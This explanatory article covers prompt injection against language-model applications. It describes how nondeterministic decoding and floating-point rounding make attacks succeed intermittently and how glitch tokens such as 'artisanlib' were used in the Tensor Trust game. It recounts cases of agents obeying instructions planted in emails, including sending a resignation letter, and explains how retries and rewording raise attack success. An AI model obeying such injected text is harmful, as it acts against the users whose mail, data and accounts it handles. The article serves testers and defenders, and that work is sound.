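# Non-determinism and single-token bypasses in prompt injection

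## What is prompt injection, and why can the same attack fail and then succeed?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of those from the software's operator or user. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. His first example came from Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

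That did little harm, since GPT-3 could only write text. Current models also browse the web, edit code and send email. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has named prompt injection the top risk to language-model applications in every edition of its list since 2023, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

### Direct and indirect injection

An assistant that searches, summarises and sends a user's email takes in text from three sources: its operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the emails that the request concerns, which the software adds. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks that players devised in an online game, opens with the example of an inbox-search tool like this. A malicious user could type a query that makes the model reveal its system prompt, and then use the prompt to build a copycat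 product. This is direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the person using the system. A spammer could also send the user an email containing an instruction to list that email first in every search. This is indirect prompt injection, because the spammer never uses the assistant. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction, and adds that an indirect attack depends on the attacker being able to alter outside material that the model will take in, such as a document or a web page.

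*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and listed email as a delivery route. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an email attack that the company's own automated attacker found in testing. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI used the exploit to train a more resistant version of the agent. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found criminals using phishing emails designed to manipulate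 AI assistants as well as the people they serve.

The failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on a small Microsoft model and told it to summarise some emails and never act on requests inside them. One email, an ordinary note from a colleague about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send a confirmation, and the model sent it.

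### One sequence, no enforced boundary

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens for the model to read. Role tags label each part of the sequence as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat text from a tool as information, never as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that this ranking fails inside the model, because models infer where text came from largely by how it sounds. If a command in an email is phrased like a user's request, the model tends to give it a user's authority.

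Part of the reason lies in the first step of the computation. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same conversion whoever wrote the token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build an impossibility argument on this. Take the model's internal representations of trusted text and of untrusted text, and let TV (the total variation distance) measure how far apart the two distributions lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible method of telling them apart from a representation errs with probability

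½ × (1 − TV),

which is above zero whenever there is any overlap. At the embedding step there must be overlap, because a word such as "write" has the same embedding in an order and in an email. Deeper in the network, where the model has mixed each token with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, which seems to be the weakest point of the argument. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee. An injection that worked once in a million attempts would satisfy it just as well as one that worked every time, and it does not cover systems in which a separate program decides what the model is allowed to do.

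Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data by slipping stray questions into tasks. For example, they asked a model to judge whether a passage was positive or negative in tone, and added a question about what people call a group of crows. The answer, "murder", would hardly ever turn up in an analysis of tone, so if it appeared, the model had answered the question. They put each question once among the instructions and once in the data, across 9,160 items. Among the items where the model answered the question as an instruction, the score was the share where it left the question alone as data. None of the models they tested, which date from 2024 or before, scored high. Better-worded prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still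 considers marking off the data with delimiters and warnings sensible engineering, but not a hard security boundary.

### How it differs from SQL injection

Prompt injection exploits the same confusion of data with instructions as SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its queries by pasting whatever a visitor types into a form between fixed pieces of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or delete the database. Willison drew the parallel in 2022, and NIST describes the two flaws as similar, since neither system keeps data and instructions in separate channels.

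Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, though. The programmer sends the database a query containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database engine treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, never as a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Willison hoped for an equivalent interface to GPT-3, with one slot for instructions and others for data. Chat interfaces later gained separate fields for system and user text, but the model still receives a single sequence with tags in it.

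For this reason, some specialists distrust the comparison with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the comparison leads engineers to expect a complete fix, when there may never be one. He recommends designing systems on the assumption that some injections will get through. OpenAI also considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

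A second difference affects testing. A database gives the same response to the same query as long as its data hasn't changed, so a tester can rule out a probe that has no effect and use an odd response to work out how the hidden query is built. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a post for the security company NCC Group, showed that this approach fails with language models.

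Selvi set up a small application whose hidden instructions led it to answer with a verdict of "Secure" or "Insecure". The user's input contained an injection instructing the application to always answer "Secure", but it answered "Insecure". Someone trained on SQL injection would have concluded that the application was protected. Selvi then submitted the same input several more times, with the application unchanged, and it answered "Secure". Selvi notes that players in hacking contests also find that an attack that worked for a friend fails for them, probably because the friend was luckier.

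A tester can also mistake a failed attack for a successful one, because language models sometimes make up answers that look like successes. A model asked for its hidden instructions may produce a convincing list that bears no relation to the real ones, or it may elaborate on a feature that the tester mentioned but that doesn't exist. Selvi advises repeating each attack, or minor variations of it, many times and then verifying every apparent success, which is easier for a tester who can see the real prompt. In the email example, a reply saying that a tax return was forwarded is weak evidence until someone checks the outbox.

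### How a model picks its next token

Why would identical input produce "Insecure" and then "Secure"? A model does not compose a reply in one piece. From the tokens so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, a selection rule picks one token, and the software appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many single steps, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it:

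P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The conversion from logits to probabilities is the softmax formula. If token k has the logit uₖ, then

P(token k) = exp(uₖ / t) ÷ Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and t is the temperature. A low temperature stretches the gaps between logits and favours the leading token. A high one shrinks the gaps and gives outsiders a better chance.

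Suppose the email assistant has just read an inbox that contains an injected instruction to forward a document, and it has only three candidates for the first token of its reply (the figures are invented). Two of them lead to a summary, and the third leads to a reply that obeys the attacker.

| First token | Logit | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" (summary) | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
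| "The" (summary) | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| "Forwarding" (attack) | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

The model does the same computation in all three columns, and only the temperature differs. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, so the reply begins with "Here" and the attack fails at this step. Under plain random sampling at temperature 1, the reply begins with "Forwarding" about once in 28 attempts. Because every later token depends on the ones before it, a reply that begins with "Forwarding" tends to continue in that direction.

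Top-p sampling lies between these two rules. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales their probabilities to total 100%. With a threshold of 90% and a temperature of 1, "Here" and "The" together reach 96.5%, so "Forwarding" is dropped and the other two rise to about 73% and 27%. At temperature 2, the same pair reaches only 87.8%, so "Forwarding" stays in and has about a one-in-eight chance of being picked.

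Randomness was introduced to improve the prose that models write, well before prompt injection was a concern. Holtzman and colleagues found that in open-ended writing, methods that search for the most probable text gave bland and repetitive results even with the best models of 2019, while sampling from the full range of tokens gave incoherent ones. They proposed top-p sampling as a compromise.

### The probability p

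Some of the possible replies to a given injection achieve the attacker's goal. Their probabilities add up to p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. (This p is unrelated to the threshold in top-p sampling.) For an agent that takes several actions in turn, the sum is over whole sequences of actions. A value of p applies only to one combination of attack, scenario, model, defences and settings, and may change if any of these changes.

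In Selvi's demonstration, the same input both failed and succeeded, so p was above 0 and below 1, but a handful of repeats is too few to show where in between. Published attack success rates, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack works, have the same uncertainty. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content it is meant to refuse), treats the success rate as a random variable and warns that an attack reported at 70% could come out at 50% or 85% in a repeat of the experiment.

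A tester who runs an injection once and sees the defence hold has learned little about how often the attack works. An attack with success probability p fails on a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so the tester would see a block 99 times in 100 if p were 1%, and 70 times in 100 if p were 30%. Someone who began by thinking these two values equally probable should, after one block, put about 59% on the 1% rate and 41% on the 30% rate. Even an attack that works 19 times in 20 will fail one first test in 20.

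A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. If the same tester had seen one verified bypass, the odds would have moved to 30 to 1 in favour of the dangerous case. A test plan that tries each attack only once will mostly record blocked attempts, and a single blocked attempt is very weak evidence about the system.

An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need the first attempt to succeed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that average success across five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI attempted each task 25 times against an agent running on a 2024 model.

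A model can still give different replies to the same input at temperature zero, where decoding is meant to be greedy. If the model always took the top-scoring token, the same input should always give the same reply, so p should be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and one attempt should show which. But when Toyer and colleagues ran their game at temperature zero, players with the correct access code sometimes had to enter it more than once before it worked.

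## Why does the same prompt give different outputs, even at temperature zero?

Outputs vary for two reasons. First, at temperatures above zero, the software deliberately samples tokens at random. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value (the seed) into a random-looking series of numbers, so an operator can repeat the series by fixing the seed. Second, two runs on identical input can produce slightly different logits, an unintended effect of computer arithmetic. Neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero prevents this, which may explain why correct codes sometimes failed in the game run by Toyer and colleagues.

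### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by an AI company, gives an example with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format can only hold 1250. How much a longer sum loses in this way depends on the order of the additions:

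(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. On the first line, the format has too few digits to store the effect of adding 0.1 to such a large number, so the subtraction gives 0. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first, which leaves 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

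Language models usually run in coarser formats than the one in this example. A common one is BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, only 7 of them for the digits after the leading one. Just above 1, the numbers it can represent are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show the effect. If the two small numbers are added first, their total is slightly more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to about 1.008. If the 1 comes second, the small numbers are added to it separately. Each is less than half a step, so the result rounds back to exactly 1 both times. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

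### From server load to a different answer

Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of additions at once. Some GPU operations add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first, but a typical language model uses none of these operations when it generates text. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same replies. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. Finishing order is a common explanation for varying logits, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes Yuan and colleagues' version of it as an example of an incomplete account.

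A GPU works more efficiently when it processes many users' requests together, so a server groups them into batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. The software divides up the additions to suit the batch size. Each GPU core can do a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and combines their partial results. For example, it may split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20. This changes the rounding and therefore the logits, though none of the other users' text gets into the reply.

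Reusing earlier computation, like changing the batch size, can regroup the additions. Serving software often saves its computation for the start of a prompt, such as an email assistant's long system prompt, and reuses it for the next request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits computed from scratch with logits computed after such reuse, on a small Llama model running in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. With vLLM's standard settings, only 3 of 14 comparisons matched exactly.

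Under greedy decoding, a slight difference in the logits usually has no effect because the top-scoring token stays the same. It matters when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The first run therefore chose "know" and the second chose "have", so the two answers continued from different text.

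Such flips are rare per token, but a single one can change the rest of the reply. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in shared batches, fixing each reply at 512 tokens. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. But after the first difference, most replies diverged again almost at once.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

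If that token had decided whether an email assistant obeyed an injected instruction, p would have been 0.8% under greedy decoding, not 0. Most injections will not produce such a near-tie. In the invented example of the previous section, rounding would be very unlikely to close the gap of 3 between the logits of "Here" and "Forwarding". But a near-tie can also occur after the first token. A harmless difference early in a long reply, or in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, changes the text that a later decision depends on.

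### How often the outcome changes

Different wording is much more common than a different result. Yuan and colleagues ran four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. They repeated every test on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 configurations. On a competition test with 30 problems, where one answer moves the score by more than 3 points, the standard deviation was about 9 points.

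The effect of load alone seems modest. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing the load altered a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. None of these studies measured injections, but they suggest that a tester who sees two differently worded refusals at temperature zero shouldn't conclude that the attack sometimes works.

In production, the model processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, so the same attack can succeed or fail when the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. A tester who sends requests one at a time to an otherwise idle server will tend to get the same reply every time, and may wrongly conclude that a blocked attack always fails.

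Changing the number format has a larger effect than load. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports tests of a small chat model in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format that gives more bits to the digits. Each format reproduced its own output perfectly, but the two formats gave identical output for only 41% of prompts. Test results from a model in one format therefore may not hold exactly for a production copy in another.

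### What it costs to remove the variation

Using FP32 throughout is the simplest remedy, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting each one to 32 bits just before use. This cut memory use by 34% compared with full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but the order of the additions can still vary.

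Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU programs (kernels) for the three kinds of model operation that involve long sums, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, the company divided the work the same way for every batch size, which reduced the speed of that operation by about 20%. Attention, the operation in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other, was harder. Standard software may split a sum over 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, but choose a different number of parts when the load changes. The new version fixes the size of each part, so it always splits those 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

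With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with its standard settings. The deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the company improved the attention kernel. The company had made little effort to optimise either deterministic version.

Developers of serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, and vLLM has one too. Later measurements confirm that these modes can slow generation substantially. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels,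 and speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes took up to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

Much of that slowdown now looks avoidable. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at full speed, then recheck it in fixed-size blocks and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of their requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels, many of which are individually batch-invariant, and stopped the software from switching between them as the load changes. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding to keep the shape of each computation constant, and reports 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant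 inference.

Whether a serving program's "deterministic" mode is actually deterministic depends on the model. Qin and colleagues tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the software splits a long prompt, and whether it reuses earlier computation. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration of both programs failed some comparisons of every kind. The test required every bit of the logits to match, and most mismatches would not change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with machine-checked proofs of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

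### What is available in 2026

Operators who run a model on their own hardware can choose deterministic output. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes a feature that provides this, which is still in beta and has to be switched on. The page lists Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3 among the models on which the developers have verified it. The feature also works at temperatures above zero if the request supplies a fixed seed, so the same input produces the same reply whatever the load.

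Customers of commercial models have less control. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. Some newer models no longer let customers set the temperature freely. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if they set the temperature or the thresholds that limit which tokens the software may pick. OpenRouter (2026), a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, lists the same settings as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7. Someone testing such a model can't request greedy decoding and has to treat each reply as one draw from a distribution.

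A commercial provider can also update a model, move it to other hardware or alter the software around it while keeping the model's name, and may not tell anyone. Even an announced change can be easy to miss. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic restricted the tool its hosted agents use to fetch web pages. The tool now refuses an address that has appeared only in, for example, an attached document or a file the agent has read. An injection in a document that persuaded an agent to send data to the attacker's address through this tool could have worked on 6 October and failed two days later, with the same model and the same text. When two tests run weeks apart give different results, the cause may therefore be a change in the service rather than sampling or rounding.

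### Would deterministic output be safer?

If an operator makes inference deterministic and sets the temperature to zero, an injection's probability of success, p, is exactly 0 or 1 for any complete input. An attacker whose injection has failed then gains nothing by submitting the same input again, whereas with sampled output each repeat is another chance to succeed. A fixed seed gives the same protection at higher temperatures, unless the attacker can choose the seed and try again with a new one.

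This protection is limited because p depends on the whole input, and the attacker usually writes only part of it. An email assistant's input also contains the user's request and other people's messages. A spammer who sends one email to 10,000 inboxes is therefore trying 10,000 different inputs, even if every assistant is deterministic.

Nor does determinism stop an attacker from rewording the injection. Suppose an attacker has 100 wordings, and that with sampled output each works 5% of the time. Suppose too that deterministic output leaves the average unchanged, so that 5 of the wordings always work and 95 never do. The chances of success (for invented figures, with everything else in the input held constant) are these:

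| What the attacker does | Sampled output | Deterministic output |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one random wording 20 times | 64% | 5% |
| Submits 20 different wordings once each | 64% | 68% |
| Submits again a wording that has worked once | 5% | 100% |

Determinism stops an attacker who only resends the same failed prompt. It makes almost no difference to one who changes the wording each time, and it helps one who has already found a wording that works. That attacker may have found it without sending anything to the target, by testing wordings on their own copy of an open-weight model with the same settings. Rewording takes little effort, since even a very small change in the input can shift the logits.

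The table depends on the assumption that the average success rate stays the same. It might not, because greedy decoding could suppress the low-probability replies in which an attack succeeds, as it did with "Forwarding" in the invented inbox. But greedy decoding also makes an attack that usually works succeed every time, and measurements on jailbreaks suggest that the two effects roughly cancel. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, estimated the success probability of each of 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average for a single attempt was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while individual prompts' probabilities became far more spread out as the temperature rose. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, likewise found no systematic effect of the target model's temperature on attack success.

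The most detailed evidence on individual prompts comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a study of refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

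| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A lower temperature makes refusals more consistent, but it didn't make the models refuse more. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some replies at that setting were too incoherent to count as help.

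The changes at temperature zero are harder to interpret. Seeds should have no effect there, and rounding probably caused much of the variation, since Larsen ran the models in batches without deterministic settings. Llama gave the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. But the labelling model was also inconsistent. For nine of the 81 Qwen 2.5 requests whose label changed, all five replies were identical, so the labelling model must have caused the change.

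Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the label changed for 24.9% of requests on average. If partial help counts as refusal, the average falls to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and those about self-harm were the most stable. The label seems to change mainly when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

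Larsen also estimated what an attacker gains by repeating the same request. In about 87% of the 3,504 pairs of model and request, the model never complied in 20 tries. In the rest, the median number of tries needed was 2. Deterministic output would remove the benefit of repetition for an attacker who can't or won't reword the request.

Larsen tested small models with direct requests that contained no attack text or injected instructions, so the percentages don't carry over to an agent reading a hostile email. The study does show that repeating an unchanged request can produce a different result, and that setting the temperature to zero on ordinary serving software reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

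The stronger argument for determinism is that it helps with testing. If a bypass turns up, a developer can replay it exactly, change the system prompt or a filter, and see whether the change stopped it. With sampled output, the attack might have failed the second time anyway. Gond and colleagues expect operators to want determinism for selected work, such as evaluation and auditing, and not for all traffic. Under that plan the production system still varies, so an attack that depends on a near-tie between tokens may fail in every deterministic test and occasionally work on a customer. Rerunning a deterministic suite of 500 injections every night also still tests only 500 inputs.

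## Why can a single token change what a model does?

An injection that differs from a tested one by a single token is a new input, and the model may respond to it differently even if every computation is deterministic. Sometimes the extra token is a glitch token, which was rare or absent in training and causes erratic behaviour. But an ordinary space or punctuation mark can also change the response if the model was already close to giving a different one.

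### Where glitch tokens come from

Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. Most use byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. The program repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

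Common words become single tokens this way, but so does any odd string that appears often enough in the sample. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several tokens of the coding model StarCoder2 to one file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan".

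Each token's embedding starts with random values, and training adjusts it mainly when the token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, its embedding keeps those values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces a model's weights. Training never adjusts the rest of the network to handle such an embedding.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the effect by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were grouping the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related words and kept finding the same few strange strings near the centres. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and tested ChatGPT on the ones it failed to repeat. This left 374 problem tokens.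 About 241 were fragments that ChatGPT completed into a familiar word, such as "physics" for "ysics". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words.

Some of these tokens also gave varying replies at temperature zero. A request to repeat one of them produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that an unfamiliar token leaves many continuations with nearly equal logits, so rounding errors determine which one the model produces. They did not measure the logits, but their guess is consistent with the near-ties measured in later work on numerical noise. They also suggested that the tokens came from web text that OpenAI left out of the training data, such as online-shop software and gaming logs, but offered this only as a partial explanation.

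### Finding them in a model's weights

Land and Bartolo supplied much better evidence for that explanation. Their method looks for traces of missing training in the embeddings. In most of the models they tested, the simplest indicator is the length (norm) of a token's input embedding, because weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens. Other models use one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Training pushes down the scores of tokens that never occur, so their embeddings move in a shared direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo take the average embedding u of tokens known to be unused and calculate how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

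cosine distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero suggests that a token is under-trained. The most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary are then tested with prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token. A token is confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% for every prompt.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. When they ran the repetition test on almost the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of those were on the 2% shortlist.

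Comparisons between models also support the explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2 model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was one of the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the vocabulary and the model, had only 10 confirmed tokens. Across all the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

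What happens inside the model afterwards is less clear. *GlitchProber* (2024) found abnormal activity in the attention layers and in the layers between them when a model processed glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to cluster together, and used this to detect them faster. Neither finding explains why one token produces an insult and another produces an evasion.

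### Glitch tokens in current models

The problem persists in models newer than those in which Rumbelow and Watkins found it. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Finke had found the token by examining gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that has downloadable weights and shares GPT-5's vocabulary.

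But the gpt-oss embeddings don't fit the simplest account. About 936 of them had very low norms, but nearly all of these belonged to reserved tokens or bytes that hardly occur in text. The odd strings, including some in Abkhaz and many from Chinese spam sites, had unusually high norms, so a search for low norms alone would have missed them. GPT-5 could partly explain one of the spam strings, so Finke concluded that the string had occurred in training, probably only a few times. A commenter objected that many factors affect an embedding's norm and that only further experiments could separate them.

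In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the whole vocabulary of each of ten open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three. By that standard, 12% to 20% of the tokens in each vocabulary were glitches. If only failures to repeat are counted, the range is about 7% to 10%. These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch after a single inexact repetition, while Land and Bartolo required the token's probability to stay below 1% in every prompt.

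In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly described an icon library when its name was written "fort awesome". Without the space, the tokeniser encoded the name as a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. To repair such errors, the researchers' software replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same characters before the model reads the input. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Since the characters stayed the same, the experiment shows that most of these failures were caused by the encoding rather than the meaning of the string.

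Tang and colleagues applied the same repair in a safety test. They inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and another model judged 23.4% of the replies unsafe. When they re-encoded the glitch tokens, the figure fell to 6.1%. Land and Bartolo had suggested that under-trained tokens might help attackers get past safeguards but had not tested the idea, so this is much stronger evidence than they had. However, Tang and colleagues did not run the same requests without the inserted text, so the study does not show how much the glitch tokens raised the unsafe rate. The requests also came directly from a user and contained no injected instructions.

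### Tensor Trust and "artisanlib"

The best-known use of a glitch token in prompt injection comes from Tensor Trust, an online game run by Toyer and colleagues. Each player had a bank account guarded by a language model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo. The player wrote an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction, and the game accepted this defence only if the model replied "access granted" to the correct code. Attackers couldn't see the defence but could submit any text within length limits. The game placed that text between the two instructions and sent the whole prompt to the model.

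Under the scoring rule in *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), an attack succeeded only if the model's entire reply was "access granted", ignoring capitals and surrounding punctuation. If the reply began with those words and continued, the attack failed. A successful attacker took 10% of the defender's balance, or 5% if the defence had no closing instruction.

Toyer and colleagues released 126,808 attacks from a prompt injection game, 69,906 of them distinct. A few weeks into the game, players began adding the string "artisanlib" to their attacks. A blogger had already listed it among the tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat. Toyer and colleagues report that adding it often made the model ignore the defender's opening or closing instruction.

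They then used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, to sort 3,912 successful attacks by strategy. It assigned 83 of them, about 2%, to the "artisanlib" group. This count roughly measures how popular the token was among successful attacks, not how effective it was. The sample left out failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate success rates with or without the token, and many attacks combined several tricks, which makes the token's effect hard to isolate.

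A trick's popularity in the game depended heavily on copying. Chen and colleagues analysed the full log of 563,349 records, including 415,644 attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. Players could read every attack made on their own account. Within a week, they had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that had not reached them. A trick could therefore spread because it had worked once against someone who then copied it along with the rest of the attack. The players' experience makes it plausible that "artisanlib" helped, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs the same attacks repeatedly with and without it.

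### Text that imitates special tokens

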